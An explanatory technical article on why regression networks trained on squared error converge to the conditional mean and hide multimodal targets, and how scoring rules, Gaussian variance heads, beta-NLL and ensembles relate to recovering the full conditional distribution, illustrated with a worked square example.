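# Why regression networks trained on squared error hide multimodal uncertainty, and how generative output heads recover the full conditional distribution

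## Regression, ambiguous targets and conditional distributions

A regression network is a neural network that predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature or the angle of a robot's elbow, from other information. In many regression problems each input has one right answer, give or take some noise, and a network that outputs a single number works well. In others, some inputs have two or more right answers that lie far apart. A single number cannot express that, and the usual training method, which penalises squared error, pushes the output towards the average of the answers, which may itself be wrong. A network can instead output a probability distribution over the possible answers.

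Training starts from a set of examples, each a pair of an input x and a target y, the value that the network should produce for that input. The network is a function f with many adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. A loss function turns the gap between the prediction f(x) and the target y into one number, and an optimisation algorithm changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. The commonest loss for regression is the mean squared error over the n examples:

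$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

The output f(x) is a point prediction, a single value with no statement of how far off it may be.

A network of this sort has two parts, a backbone and an output head. The backbone contains most of the layers and turns the input into a list of intermediate numbers, the features. The output head, often a single small layer, turns the features into the prediction. Engineers can replace the head and keep the backbone, and the new head can add few weights. In *Pointwise Metrics Mislead*, Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues (2026) put different heads on a four-layer backbone with about 49,800 weights. The head for a point prediction added 129 weights, and a head that outputs six numbers, enough to specify a distribution with two peaks, added 774.

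### The conditional distribution

Fix one input x and imagine collecting every example that shares it. Their targets will generally differ. The conditional distribution, p(y|x), gives the probabilities of all possible targets y for that x. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, argued that this is the thing to model. The joint distribution of inputs and targets factors as p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x), and for predicting y at a new x only the first factor matters. (The second describes which inputs are common, which helps in judging whether to trust a prediction.)

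When y is continuous, p(y|x) is a density. The probability that the target falls in a short interval of width Δ around y is about p(y|x) times Δ, and the area under the curve is 1. The density can exceed 1 where the distribution is narrow, because it is not a probability. A mode is a separate peak of the density. A sample is one value drawn at random according to the density, so when many are drawn, they cluster around the modes. A generative head is an output head that represents a distribution over targets and allows sampling from it.

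A distribution with several modes is called multimodal, and only this sense of the word concerns ambiguous targets. In most writing about AI, a multimodal model is one that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images. Robotics papers sometimes need both senses. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compare robot controllers across "input modalities" such as camera pixels and language, and also ask whether the controllers' actions show "multi-modality", meaning several distinct courses of action for one observation.

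### The square example

Baattrup and colleagues built a test problem small enough to compare a network's output with the true p(y|x). They drew y uniformly from [-5, 5] and set x to y² plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. In this square example, the network receives x and has to recover y. Because y and -y give the same distribution of x, the network cannot determine the sign of y from x.

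Bayes' rule gives the exact answer. All values of y in the range are equally likely beforehand, so the conditional density at y is proportional to the density of the noise, x - y², which that y would require:

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-y^2)^2}{2\cdot 0.5^2}\right),\qquad -5\le y\le 5$$

The constant of proportionality has no simple formula, but numerical integration over a grid of y values supplies it.

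When x = 9, the exponent is zero at y = 3 and y = -3, so the density has two modes of equal height. Near y = 3 the function y² has slope 6, so noise of 0.5 in x corresponds to a shift of 0.5/6, or about 0.08, in y. Each peak is therefore very nearly a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.08 that holds half of the probability, and its maximum density is about 2.4. At y = 0 the density is lower by a factor of e¹⁶², or about 10⁷⁰. A network trained on squared error approaches y = 0 for this input, because 0 is the average of the two answers.

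The ambiguity is milder at other inputs. At x = 1 the modes are at +1 and -1, each with a width of about 0.25, and the density at zero is about 14% of its peak value. Around x = 0 the two modes merge into one flat-topped hump. Inputs in the same problem thus range gradually from ambiguous to unambiguous.

### Where several valid answers come from

Squaring is a toy version of a very common situation in which the network has to invert a many-to-one process. Ghahramani (1994), in *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation*, distinguished the forward direction, from cause to effect, from the inverse one. A robot arm's joint angles determine the position of its hand, so the forward direction is a function. Controlling the arm requires the inverse, which is finding joint angles that put the hand at a given position. For an arm with three joints that moves in a plane,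 one of Ghahramani's cases, there are generally many solutions, because the arm can reach the same point with its joints bent in different ways. Similarly, different tongue positions can produce the same vowel, though this is because of symmetries in the vocal tract rather than an extra joint.

Hidden variables have the same effect even when the process is deterministic. In *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) trained networks on a quantity s that changes over time according to ds/dt = r + s². The network must predict the course of s from its starting value, without seeing r, which varies between examples. From the same starting value, s = 0, s falls towards -1 and settles if r = -1, but grows without limit if r = +1. Particle physics provides a less artificial example. When a pair of top quarks decays in a way that produces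 two neutrinos, the neutrinos escape the detector, and an algorithm has to reconstruct the quarks' momenta without them.

People are another source of ambiguity, because they do the same task differently. Robots often learn from human demonstrations, with the robot's observation as x and the demonstrated movement as y. In one task from *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019), which drew on 54 people, participants had to lay a towel flat on a table. Starting from similarly crumpled towels, one person picked up a side, put it down in a better place and pushed the remaining flap open. Another took hold of a corner and worked the cloth flat by lifting and dragging. Both succeeded, but a movement halfway between the two might not.

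How much demonstrators disagree can vary within a single task. Push-T is a standard test in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. *PRISM* (2026) reports that demonstrations split between left and right pushes when the robot starts near the middle of the T's top edge, but mostly go the same way when it starts near a corner. A controller trained on ambiguous demonstrations may not reproduce the ambiguity. When Pan and colleagues sampled many actions from a trained generative controller with the robot on the T's axis of symmetry, all of them went to one side.

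Finally, chaos leaves the distant future uncertain even with exact laws and a very good measurement, because small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Forecasters of tropical cyclones handle uncertainty about the starting state by running an ensemble, a set of simulations of one storm that begin from slightly different positions. Sometimes the ensemble splits into two branches, and why and when this happens has long been a puzzle. In the prevailing account, described in *Solving the puzzle of tropical cyclone track bifurcation* (2026), a storm drifts with the large-scale flow around it, and the steering effects of two competing wind systems can nearly cancel in a region between them called a "col". The average of the two branches is a track through the gap between them.

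### What more data can and cannot remove

Researchers divide predictive uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in p(y|x) itself, which remains even with unlimited data. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about what p(y|x) is, and it comes from limited data or an imperfect model. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, points out that anyone who knew p(y|x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty at that x, even if p(y|x) put weight on several answers.

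Separate modes can therefore remain no matter how much data is collected. In the square example at x = 9, more examples improve the estimates of each peak's location, width and probability, but they don't help predict whether the next y will be positive. Guilhoto and colleagues make the same point about scientific problems in general, and add that methods aimed mainly at epistemic uncertainty, such as averaging several networks that each make a point prediction, will generally miss separate modes.

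Adding an input can reduce uncertainty that more data cannot. If the network also receives the sign of y, one of the peaks vanishes. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) stresses that uncertainty is irreducible only relative to a choice of inputs and model, because a richer model that tracks additional hidden quantities can resolve what a simpler model has to treat as noise.

Epistemic uncertainty is widely defined as the part that more data removes, but its standard measure is the information that the unknown state of the world carries about the target. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the two can contradict each other. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. Every training example has x = 0, and its label is a fresh coin toss independent of the hidden one. At x = 1, the label always equals the hidden result. No number of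 training examples at x = 0 provides any information about the label at x = 1. Yet the uncertainty is not aleatoric, since anyone who saw the hidden coin would know the label, and a single example at x = 1 removes the uncertainty completely. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty when the data bear on the inputs in question. A network for the square example trained only on inputs below 4 would have similar uncertainty at x = 9.

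### Scoring a predicted distribution

A point prediction can be compared directly with its target, but a predicted distribution is harder to judge because there is usually only one observed y for each x. A scoring rule assigns a number to a predicted distribution and an observed value. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) treat this number as a reward. Machine learning usually flips the sign so that lower is better, and the scores below follow that convention. A scoring rule is proper if, averaged over observations from the true distribution, no prediction scores better than the true distribution itself, and strictly proper if every other prediction scores worse.

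Some natural-looking rules fail this test. For example, scoring a forecast by its predicted density at the observed value rewards forecasters for exaggerating their certainty. Gneiting and Raftery show that when the true distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a forecaster scores higher on average by announcing a uniform distribution on a narrow interval around zero (any half-width under about 0.83 works) than by announcing the truth.

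Taking the logarithm cures the fault. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the log of the density that the model gave to the observed target:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\log p(y\mid x)$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is strictly proper, and its average over the training examples can serve as a loss. For x = 9 and an observed y = 3, the exact density of 2.4 gives an NLL of about -0.87, while a uniform density of 0.1 on [-5, 5] gives 2.30. Negative values are normal, since densities can exceed 1. The NLL depends only on the density at the observed value, so placing probability near that value but not on it does not lower the NLL. It also requires a density, so it cannot be computed for a point prediction.

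The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, avoids both limits for targets that are single numbers. It uses the cumulative distribution F(t), the predicted probability that the target is at most t:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{t\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dt$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) integrates the squared gap between the predicted cumulative distribution F(t) and a step function that is 0 for t below the observed value y and 1 from there on. For a point prediction ŷ, F is also a step from 0 to 1, at ŷ. The squared gap is then 1 between ŷ and y and 0 everywhere else, so the score is the absolute error |ŷ - y|. One can therefore use CRPS to compare point predictions and whole distributions on one scale, in the units of y.

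In the square example, let x = 9 and suppose the observed value is 3. A point prediction of 0 scores 3. A forecast with half its probability at each of +3 and -3 has F = ½ between them, so the squared gap is ¼ over a length of 6 and the score is 1.5. Both scores are unchanged if the observed value is -3. A point prediction of +3 scores 0 in the first case and 6 in the second, which also averages 3. The two-peaked forecast has the lowest average score of the three. Its score is above zero because a strictly proper rule gives the true distribution the lowest expected score, but that score need not be zero.

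Many generative heads supply samples ŷ₁, …, ŷ_N in place of a formula for F. The CRPS then has an estimate that needs only distances:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}|\hat y_k-y|\;-\;\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{j}|\hat y_k-\hat y_j|$$

The first term is the average distance from the samples to the observed value, and the second gives credit for spread among the samples.

A good score depends on calibration and sharpness. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the predicted distributions are, regardless of the observed values. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) propose that forecasters should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. In the square example, a forecaster who ignored x and always predicted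 the uniform distribution on [-5, 5] would be calibrated across all inputs but unhelpful for any particular one.

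## What a network trained on squared error learns

For each input x, the output that minimizes expected squared error is the mean of the conditional distribution, E[y|x], whatever the shape of that distribution. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra and also gives the error that remains even for the best possible network.

### Deriving the conditional mean

Bishop starts from the mean squared error and lets the number of training examples grow without limit. The average over examples then becomes an average over the joint distribution of x and y:

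$$L(f)=\iint \bigl(f(x)-y\bigr)^2\,p(y\mid x)\,p(x)\,dy\,dx$$

Write m(x) for E[y|x]. Adding and subtracting m(x) inside the bracket changes nothing, and expanding the square gives three terms:

$$(f-y)^2=(f-m)^2+2(f-m)(m-y)+(m-y)^2$$

Now hold x fixed and average over y. The first term does not contain y, so it stays as it is. In the middle term f - m is a constant, and the average of m - y is zero because m is the average of y, so the whole term vanishes. The third term averages to the variance of y at that x. Averaging over x as well leaves

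$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-m(x))^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

Only the first part depends on the network's weights. It is never negative, and it is zero when f(x) = m(x) for every input that occurs. The conditional mean therefore minimises the loss, and the remaining loss is the average variance of the targets around it. A real network reaches this minimum only if it is flexible enough to represent m and training finds the right weights.

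In the square example, half the targets at x = 9 lie near +3 and half near -3, so an output of a has an expected loss of a² + 9. During training, each example with y = 3 pulls the output up in proportion to 3 - a, and each example with y = -3 pulls it down in proportion to 3 + a. The pulls balance at a = 0. This output is never right, but its loss is 9, while an output of +3 is right half the time and has a loss of 18.

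### Why more data does not reveal the modes

The best output depends only on the mean of p(y|x), so two distributions with the same mean lead to the same network. At x = 9, the targets could form two narrow peaks at ±3, a single Gaussian with standard deviation 3, or a flat distribution from -5.2 to 5.2. All three have mean 0 and variance 9, so they give the same best output and the same remaining loss.

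More examples bring f closer to m, and a larger network can represent m more accurately, but m does not show the modes. Too little data can hide this problem, because a large network can then fit each target individually, with an output near +3 at one input and near -3 at the next. With more examples, this overfitting disappears and the output settles at 0.

In the square example, p(y|x) is symmetric about zero for every x, so m(x) = 0 everywhere and the ideal network always outputs 0. Its expected loss is the average of y² over [-5, 5], which is 25/3, so its root mean squared error (RMSE) is √(25/3) = 2.89. Baattrup and colleagues measured 2.877 for their trained network. The best prediction without x is also 0, so knowing x does not reduce the expected squared error, even though x = 9 narrows y from an interval of length 10 to two peaks, each about 0.08 wide.

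When the target has many components, squared error sums over them, so each output converges to the conditional mean of its component. If the target is an image, the result is blurry. Blau and Michaeli (2017) showed this in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* without training a network. They built pictures out of small images from a known collection of 59,400 handwritten digits and blanks, then added Gaussian noise. Because the collection was finite, they could compute the conditional mean of the clean picture exactly, and it was a blurry overlay of digits that resembled nothing in the collection.

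Trained networks can also fall short of the conditional mean. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, trained networks to predict the next frame of a video and attributed the blur in their predictions to averaging over possible futures. They scored the moving parts of 378 test videos by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of squared error on which higher is better. The network trained on squared error scored 27.6, while repeating the last frame unchanged scored 28.6. A network that had reached the conditional mean should not score worse than a repeated frame on a measure of squared error, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. The training videos came from a different collection, which probably contributed.

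### The Gaussian interpretation

Many papers state that squared error assumes Gaussian noise. The connection is real. Suppose that y equals f(x) plus Gaussian noise with a constant standard deviation σ. The negative log-likelihood of one example is then

$$-\log p(y\mid x)=\frac{(f(x)-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma+\tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

and for any fixed σ, the f that minimises it is the f that minimises squared error. The implication runs in one direction only. The derivation of the conditional mean used no property of p(y|x) except that its mean and variance exist, and Bishop says explicitly that least squares does not require Gaussian targets.

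Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the general result. Under weak conditions, the mean is always an optimal forecast exactly when the loss for a forecast a and an outcome y has the form

$$S(a,y)=\varphi(y)-\varphi(a)-\varphi'(a)(y-a)$$

for some convex function φ. These are the Bregman functions. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error, and φ(t) = t log t gives y log(y/a) - y + a, a loss for positive quantities. Replacing squared error with another member of the family changes how heavily training penalises particular errors, but with unlimited data and a flexible network the output is still the mean.

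If the noise is not Gaussian, the output is still the conditional mean, but the targets do not follow a bell curve around f(x). Under the Gaussian assumption, the most likely value of σ² is the remaining mean squared error. In the square example, this gives a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.89 at every x, with an average NLL of 2.48. The uniform distribution on [-5, 5], which also does not depend on x, has a lower average NLL of 2.30.

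### What a correct sample costs

Imagine a forecaster who knows p(y|x) exactly and answers with one random draw ŷ from it. Given x, the draw and the true value are independent and have the same distribution, so their difference has the sum of their variances:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat y-y)^2\mid x\bigr]=2\,\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)$$

The conditional mean costs Var(y|x), half as much. At x = 9, half the draws land on the correct peak with almost no error and half land on the wrong one with a squared error of about 36, which averages 18. Over all inputs, the RMSE of the exact forecaster is √(50/3) = 4.08. The expected errors of several forecasters in the square example show how badly squared error ranks them:

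| Forecaster | RMSE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 2.89 | 2.5 |
| Always answers the positive root, √x | 4.08 | about 2.6 |
| Draws from the exact p(y\|x) | 4.08 | about 2.6 |
| Ignores x and draws uniformly from [-5, 5] | 4.08 | 3.3 |

The forecaster with full knowledge of the problem ties for the worst RMSE with one who ignores the input. Any generative head evaluated on single samples would therefore fail a benchmark that reports only RMSE. Averaging many samples from the head recovers the conditional mean and its lower RMSE, but discards the rest of the distribution, which the head was built to model.

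The factor of two is also an upper bound in image restoration. Blau and Michaeli proved that an algorithm's outputs can have the same distribution as real images with at most twice the minimum squared error, because a draw from the conditional distribution achieves this. Among 16 algorithms that magnify images fourfold, the ones with the most natural-looking outputs had an RMSE nearly √2 times that of the most accurate ones, which is nearly twice the squared error.

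An output can often match the overall distribution of y with less squared error than a random draw from p(y|x). Suppose that y is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and x is y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The conditional mean, x/2, has an expected squared error of 0.5, and a random draw from p(y|x) has an error of 1. The rescaled input x/√2 has the same overall distribution as y, and its error is only about 0.59. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) shows that drawing from the conditional distribution gives the lowest error among outputs that match the distribution of y only in special cases, such as when the input allows no better point estimate than a constant. The square example is one of these cases. Any output that depends only on x and is uniform on [-5, 5] overall has an expected squared error of exactly 50/3, because the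 conditional mean m(x) is zero and the cross term vanishes. Although x/√2 matches the overall distribution of y in the Gaussian example, it is not a sample from p(y|x), because it takes a single value for any given x.

### Absolute error and the median

An obvious remedy is to train on absolute error, |f(x) - y|, which penalises large errors less severely. The best output is then a median of p(y|x), a value with half the probability on either side. For two equal modes at +3 and -3, an output a anywhere between them has an expected loss of

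$$\tfrac12(3-a)+\tfrac12(a+3)=3$$

Moving the output towards one mode brings it closer to half the targets and moves it away from the other half by the same amount. Absolute error therefore does not favor either mode over 0.

Under absolute error the best output is the median, which falls on the more probable of two modes. With 60% of the probability at +3 and the rest at -3, the best output is +3, and it jumps to -3 once the share at +3 falls below half. This improves on squared error if any valid answer will do, though the output gives no sign of the less probable mode. With three modes, the median can be the least likely one, as when the modes at -3, 0 and +3 hold 40%, 20% and 40% of the probability. Mathieu and colleagues expected absolute error to reduce blur without removing it. Their network trained on absolute error scored 28.7 against 27.6 for squared error, and their measure of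 sharpness barely differed (24.8 against 24.7).

A network trained with a loss that rewards only exact hits predicts the most probable value, which distorts the distribution of predictions in a different way. In an example from Blau and Michaeli, the true value is -1, 0 or 1, and the input is that value plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The conditional mean can fall anywhere between -1 and 1. The most probable value is never 0 if -1 and 1 are each more than about 1.65 times as common as 0, so 0 could make up as much as 23% of the data and never be predicted. Blau and Michaeli also proved that whenever the input leaves the target uncertain, no measure of the error between one output and one target guarantees that the best outputs will have the same distribution as the true values. A particular loss may make the distributions match on a particular problem, but an arbitrarily small change in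 the data can break the match.

### Narrower populations

Scientists often care less about any one prediction than about a histogram of thousands of them. The law of total variance gives the effect of averaging on that histogram:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\bigr)$$

The proof uses the same trick as before, splitting the deviation of y from its overall mean at E[y|x]. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates the law with the example of estimating stars' masses from their brightness. The first term is the spread in mass among stars of equal brightness, and the second is the part of the total spread that brightness explains.

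An ideal network trained on squared error outputs E[y|x], so the variance of its predictions is Var(E[y|x]). This is smaller than Var(y) whenever x leaves some uncertainty about y, and the difference equals the minimum loss. If x explains 60% of the variance of y, the standard deviation of the predictions is √0.6, or about 77%, of the standard deviation of y. In the square example, the true values are spread evenly over [-5, 5], but every prediction is 0. Predictions also vary too little when the conditional distribution has a single peak, but separate modes make the gap larger because the distance between them adds to Var(y|x).

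The narrowing is a bias, so a larger dataset does not remove it. Baattrup and colleagues point out that in the top-quark problem, the experiment is meant to measure physical quantities from the tails and shape of the histogram. They also tested a common fix, which adds a training penalty for mismatch between the overall distributions of predictions and true values. This widened the histogram but did not make the predictions for individual inputs correct. In the square example, a network could satisfy such a penalty by predicting +3 at x = 9 and -3.1 at x = 9.6, with each sign chosen arbitrarily.

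Narrowed predictions also weaken any effect that researchers later estimate from them. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) considers the effect of a variable W, such as a drug, on an outcome that researchers replace with a least-squares prediction, as they do with "clocks" that estimate biological age. If W is related to the prediction only through the true outcome, the estimated effect is the real effect multiplied by the share of the outcome's variance that the prediction explains. With a share of 0.6, a drug that lowers biological age by two years appears to lower it by 1.2 years. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) describes the same problem when satellite images stand in for household surveys of poverty. The predictions pull the treated and untreated groups towards the global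 average, so the gap shrinks even in a randomised trial.

Random draws from p(y|x) would restore the width of the histogram but would not correct these estimates. Given x, a draw is independent of the drug, so the average draw in each group equals that group's average conditional mean, and the gap between the groups is just as small.

### When the average is the right answer

When a distribution has a single narrow peak, the mean lies inside it and describes it well. The mean also describes overlapping modes fairly well. Two equal Gaussians with standard deviation σ form one peak until their centres are more than 2σ apart. At a separation of 6σ, the density at the mean, midway between them, is about 2% of the peak height. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *FlowTime* that the density at the mean falls to zero as the separation grows relative to the width. They predict how long someone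 will watch a short video. Some users either skip a video at once or watch it to the end, so their average watch time rarely occurs.

Whether the conditional mean is enough depends on how the prediction is used. A platform that wants to predict the total minutes a thousand viewers will watch should add up their conditional means, whatever the shape of each distribution, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. If the loss from acting on a prediction grows with the square of its error, the mean is the best prediction for any p(y|x), even one with widely separated peaks. Gneiting argues that whoever requests a forecast should state the loss or the desired quantity in advance, since a forecast that is ideal for one loss can look poor under another. In his simulation of a volatile asset price, a forecaster who always gave the true conditional mean had a mean absolute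 error of 0.97, slightly worse than the 0.96 of one who answered 0.05 every day.

Averaging is also safe when the valid answers form a convex set, meaning that any average of valid answers is itself valid. *Learning Inverse Kinematics* (D'Souza, Vijayakumar and Schaal, 2001) used this to teach a humanoid robot to move its hand. From a fixed posture θ, the joint velocities that produce a given hand velocity form a convex set. The hand's velocity is v = J(θ)u, where u lists the joint velocities and J(θ) is a matrix that depends only on the posture. If several choices of u give the same v, their average also gives v, because multiplication by a matrix preserves averages. By contrast, averaging several sets of joint angles that put the hand at the same point can put it somewhere else.

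They therefore trained a regression model to predict the velocities of 26 joints from the desired hand velocity and the current joint angles. They first trained it on about ten minutes of small movements around random postures. After one more minute of practice on a figure of eight, the robot traced it as accurately as it did with an analytical solution. The guarantee depends on including the joint angles as input. Without them, examples with the same hand velocity would come from many postures, and their average could move the hand in the wrong direction.

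## Why a predicted variance does not show separate modes

A point prediction does not show how far the targets lie from it. The most common fix is to add a second output, so that the network predicts both a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which specify a Gaussian for each input. Nix and Weigend proposed this design in the mid-1990s in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, and passed the second output through an exponential to keep it positive. The second output adds few weights (129 in the networks that Baattrup and colleagues compared).

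Training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the Gaussian, with a variance that now depends on the input:

$$-\log p(y\mid x)=\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\tfrac12\log\sigma^2(x)+\tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

A larger variance makes the first term smaller and the second term larger, so a large variance lowers the loss only where the network's errors are large.

### What the Gaussian head converges to

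Fix x, and let m and V be the mean and variance of p(y|x). The expected squared error of an output μ is (μ - m)² + V, as the derivation of the conditional mean showed, so the expected loss is

$$\frac{(\mu-m)^2+V}{2\sigma^2}+\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\text{constant}$$

For any σ², the best μ is the conditional mean m. With μ = m, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to σ² is 1/(2σ²) - V/(2σ⁴), which is zero when σ² equals the conditional variance V. The head therefore learns the conditional mean and variance, whether or not the targets are Gaussian. It gives the same output for any two distributions with the same mean and variance.

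Predicting a variance works well when each input has one correct output plus noise. Nix and Weigend generated 1,000 examples of a wavy curve with Gaussian noise of varying strength and tested the trained network on 100,000 more. They found 67.0% of the targets within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian.

### The square example at x = 9

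At x = 9 the targets have mean 0 and variance very close to 9, so the ideal Gaussian head predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.

| At x = 9 | Exact p(y\|x) | Ideal Gaussian head |
|---|---|---|
| Density at y = 0 | about 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.13 |
| Density at y = ±3 | 2.4 | 0.08 |
| Width of the 90% region | 0.55 (two slots of 0.27) | 9.9 |
| Average NLL | -0.37 | 2.52 |

The predicted Gaussian is highest at 0, where the true density is nearly zero. It puts about half of its probability between -2 and 2, and only 4% in the two slots that hold 90% of the true probability. Its 90% interval, from -4.9 to 4.9, covers almost the whole range of y, and about one sample in ten falls outside that range, [-5, 5].

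The uniform density on [-5, 5], with its NLL of 2.30, beats the Gaussian head at every x above about 5.9, including x = 9. That is roughly half of all inputs. The Gaussian head still reproduces the overall histogram of y much better than a point prediction does. Baattrup and colleagues drew one sample per test input and compared the histogram of these samples with the true one, using a chi-squared statistic that would be near 49 for a perfect model. The point prediction scored about 434,000, the Gaussian head 5,400 and a head with two peaks 61. The Gaussian head produced too many values near the centre and too few in the tails.

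Other single-peaked distributions cannot show separate modes either. Nix and Weigend said their method suited any unimodal distribution and referred readers with multimodal targets to Bishop's mixtures.

The variance is also hard to interpret. At x = 9, about 0.007 of it comes from the width of each peak and the other 9 from the distance between the peaks. A single broad peak could also give a variance of 9, and so could a network that fits the data badly. Nix and Weigend saw the effect of a bad fit when they predicted the intensity of a laser. The measurement noise was a known and nearly uniform rounding error, but the predicted variance differed greatly between inputs because the network fitted some parts of the signal worse than others.

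### How a large variance slows the learning of the mean

Gaussian NLL can also be awkward to train. For one example, the gradients of the loss with respect to the two outputs are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma^2}=\frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

Dividing by σ² weakens the correction to the mean wherever the predicted variance is large. If the predicted variance already equals the squared error at each input, an error of 0.01 produces a gradient of size 100 for the mean, and an error of 1 produces a gradient of size 1. With a squared-error loss, the larger error would produce the larger gradient. So inputs that the network fits badly early in training get a large predicted variance and then a weak correction, and they may stay badly fitted.

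Training the mean and variance together from the start can leave the mean badly fitted. Nix and Weigend warned about this, and they first trained the mean on squared error, then fitted the variance on separate data with the mean frozen, and only then trained everything together. The problem came back when later work skipped the first two stages. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, using a sine curve with very little noise as the target. A network trained on Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL) still missed part of the curve after ten million updates, while one trained on squared error reached the best fit in 100,000. They showed that, for the mean, the NLL gradient matches that of squared error on a dataset in which each example appears with a probability proportional to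 1/σ², where σ² is the predicted variance. For the badly fitted part of the curve, that probability fell from 10⁻³ to about 10⁻⁵.

Their correction, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^{2β} and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}$$

Setting β = 0 gives ordinary NLL, and β = 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting at 0.5. When they predicted how a sliding object would move, the root mean squared error (RMSE) was 0.0192 with ordinary NLL, 0.0064 with β = 0.5 and 0.0068 with squared error. But the correction can reduce the likelihood. When they predicted depth from photographs, β = 0.5 lowered the RMSE from 0.385 to 0.379, but the log-likelihood also fell, from -4.52 to -7.50. They also note that the weighting in ordinary NLL is appropriate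 where a large variance reflects real unpredictability and harmful where the input is merely hard to learn.

Recent papers differ on how serious the problem is. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same suppression of the mean for datasets in which some target values are rare. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) avoids unstable training by having the network output μ/σ² and -1/(2σ²) instead of μ and σ². But in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026), Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues mostly did not see the problem on molecules, photographs of faces and tabular data. When they trained until the mean stopped improving, ordinary NLL, β-NLL and other variants had similar errors. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training when the validation NLL was best, before the mean had converged.

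They found that overfitted variances were the bigger difficulty. A large network can fit its training targets almost exactly, so its errors on them shrink towards zero, and so does the predicted variance. Bishop and Qazaz's *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise* described the extreme case, in which a curve passes exactly through a data point and the estimated variance there is zero. β-NLL does not prevent this, because it still fits the variance to errors on the data used to train the mean. In a test reported in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), β-NLL closed less than a tenth of the log-likelihood gap between standard training and a method that avoids fitting the variance to those errors.

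Jordahn and colleagues instead trained a network on squared error, froze it, and fitted small variance heads to its intermediate layers using held-out data. For one molecular property, this method beat the networks that learned mean and variance together, using only 200 held-out examples (about 0.2% of the size of the training set).

An overfitted variance also makes results inconsistent from run to run. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained each method 50 times at each of several training-set sizes. On Seoul bicycle-rental data, at the worst training-set size, a single run of the Gaussian head had only a 5.9% chance of scoring within 10% of the average over runs. β-NLL removed much of this inconsistency.

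None of these corrections changes the optimum, which is still the conditional mean and variance. In the square example, the mean is 0 everywhere and easy to learn, so a perfectly trained Gaussian head still places its peak at 0, between the two answers.

### Ensembles and dropout sampling

Other methods estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several predictions. A deep ensemble is a set of networks, often five, that have the same design but start from different random weights. Members trained on squared error all approach the same conditional mean. Suppose each member predicts the average of its own n examples near x = 9, where the target is equally likely to be +3 or -3. That average has a standard deviation of 3/√n, so the members' predictions would scatter around 0 by about 0.3 for n = 100 and 0.03 for n = 10,000. Their disagreement shrinks as the data grow, even though the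 two possible targets remain 6 apart.

Even on ordinary data, disagreement between networks can greatly understate the spread of the targets. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) compared this disagreement with the variance predicted by a Gaussian head on Boston house prices. Using disagreement as the variance, networks trained on squared error had an average NLL of 17.28 in an ensemble of five and 10.61 in an ensemble of ten (lower is better). A single network with a Gaussian head had an NLL of 2.55, although its RMSE was slightly worse than that of either ensemble.

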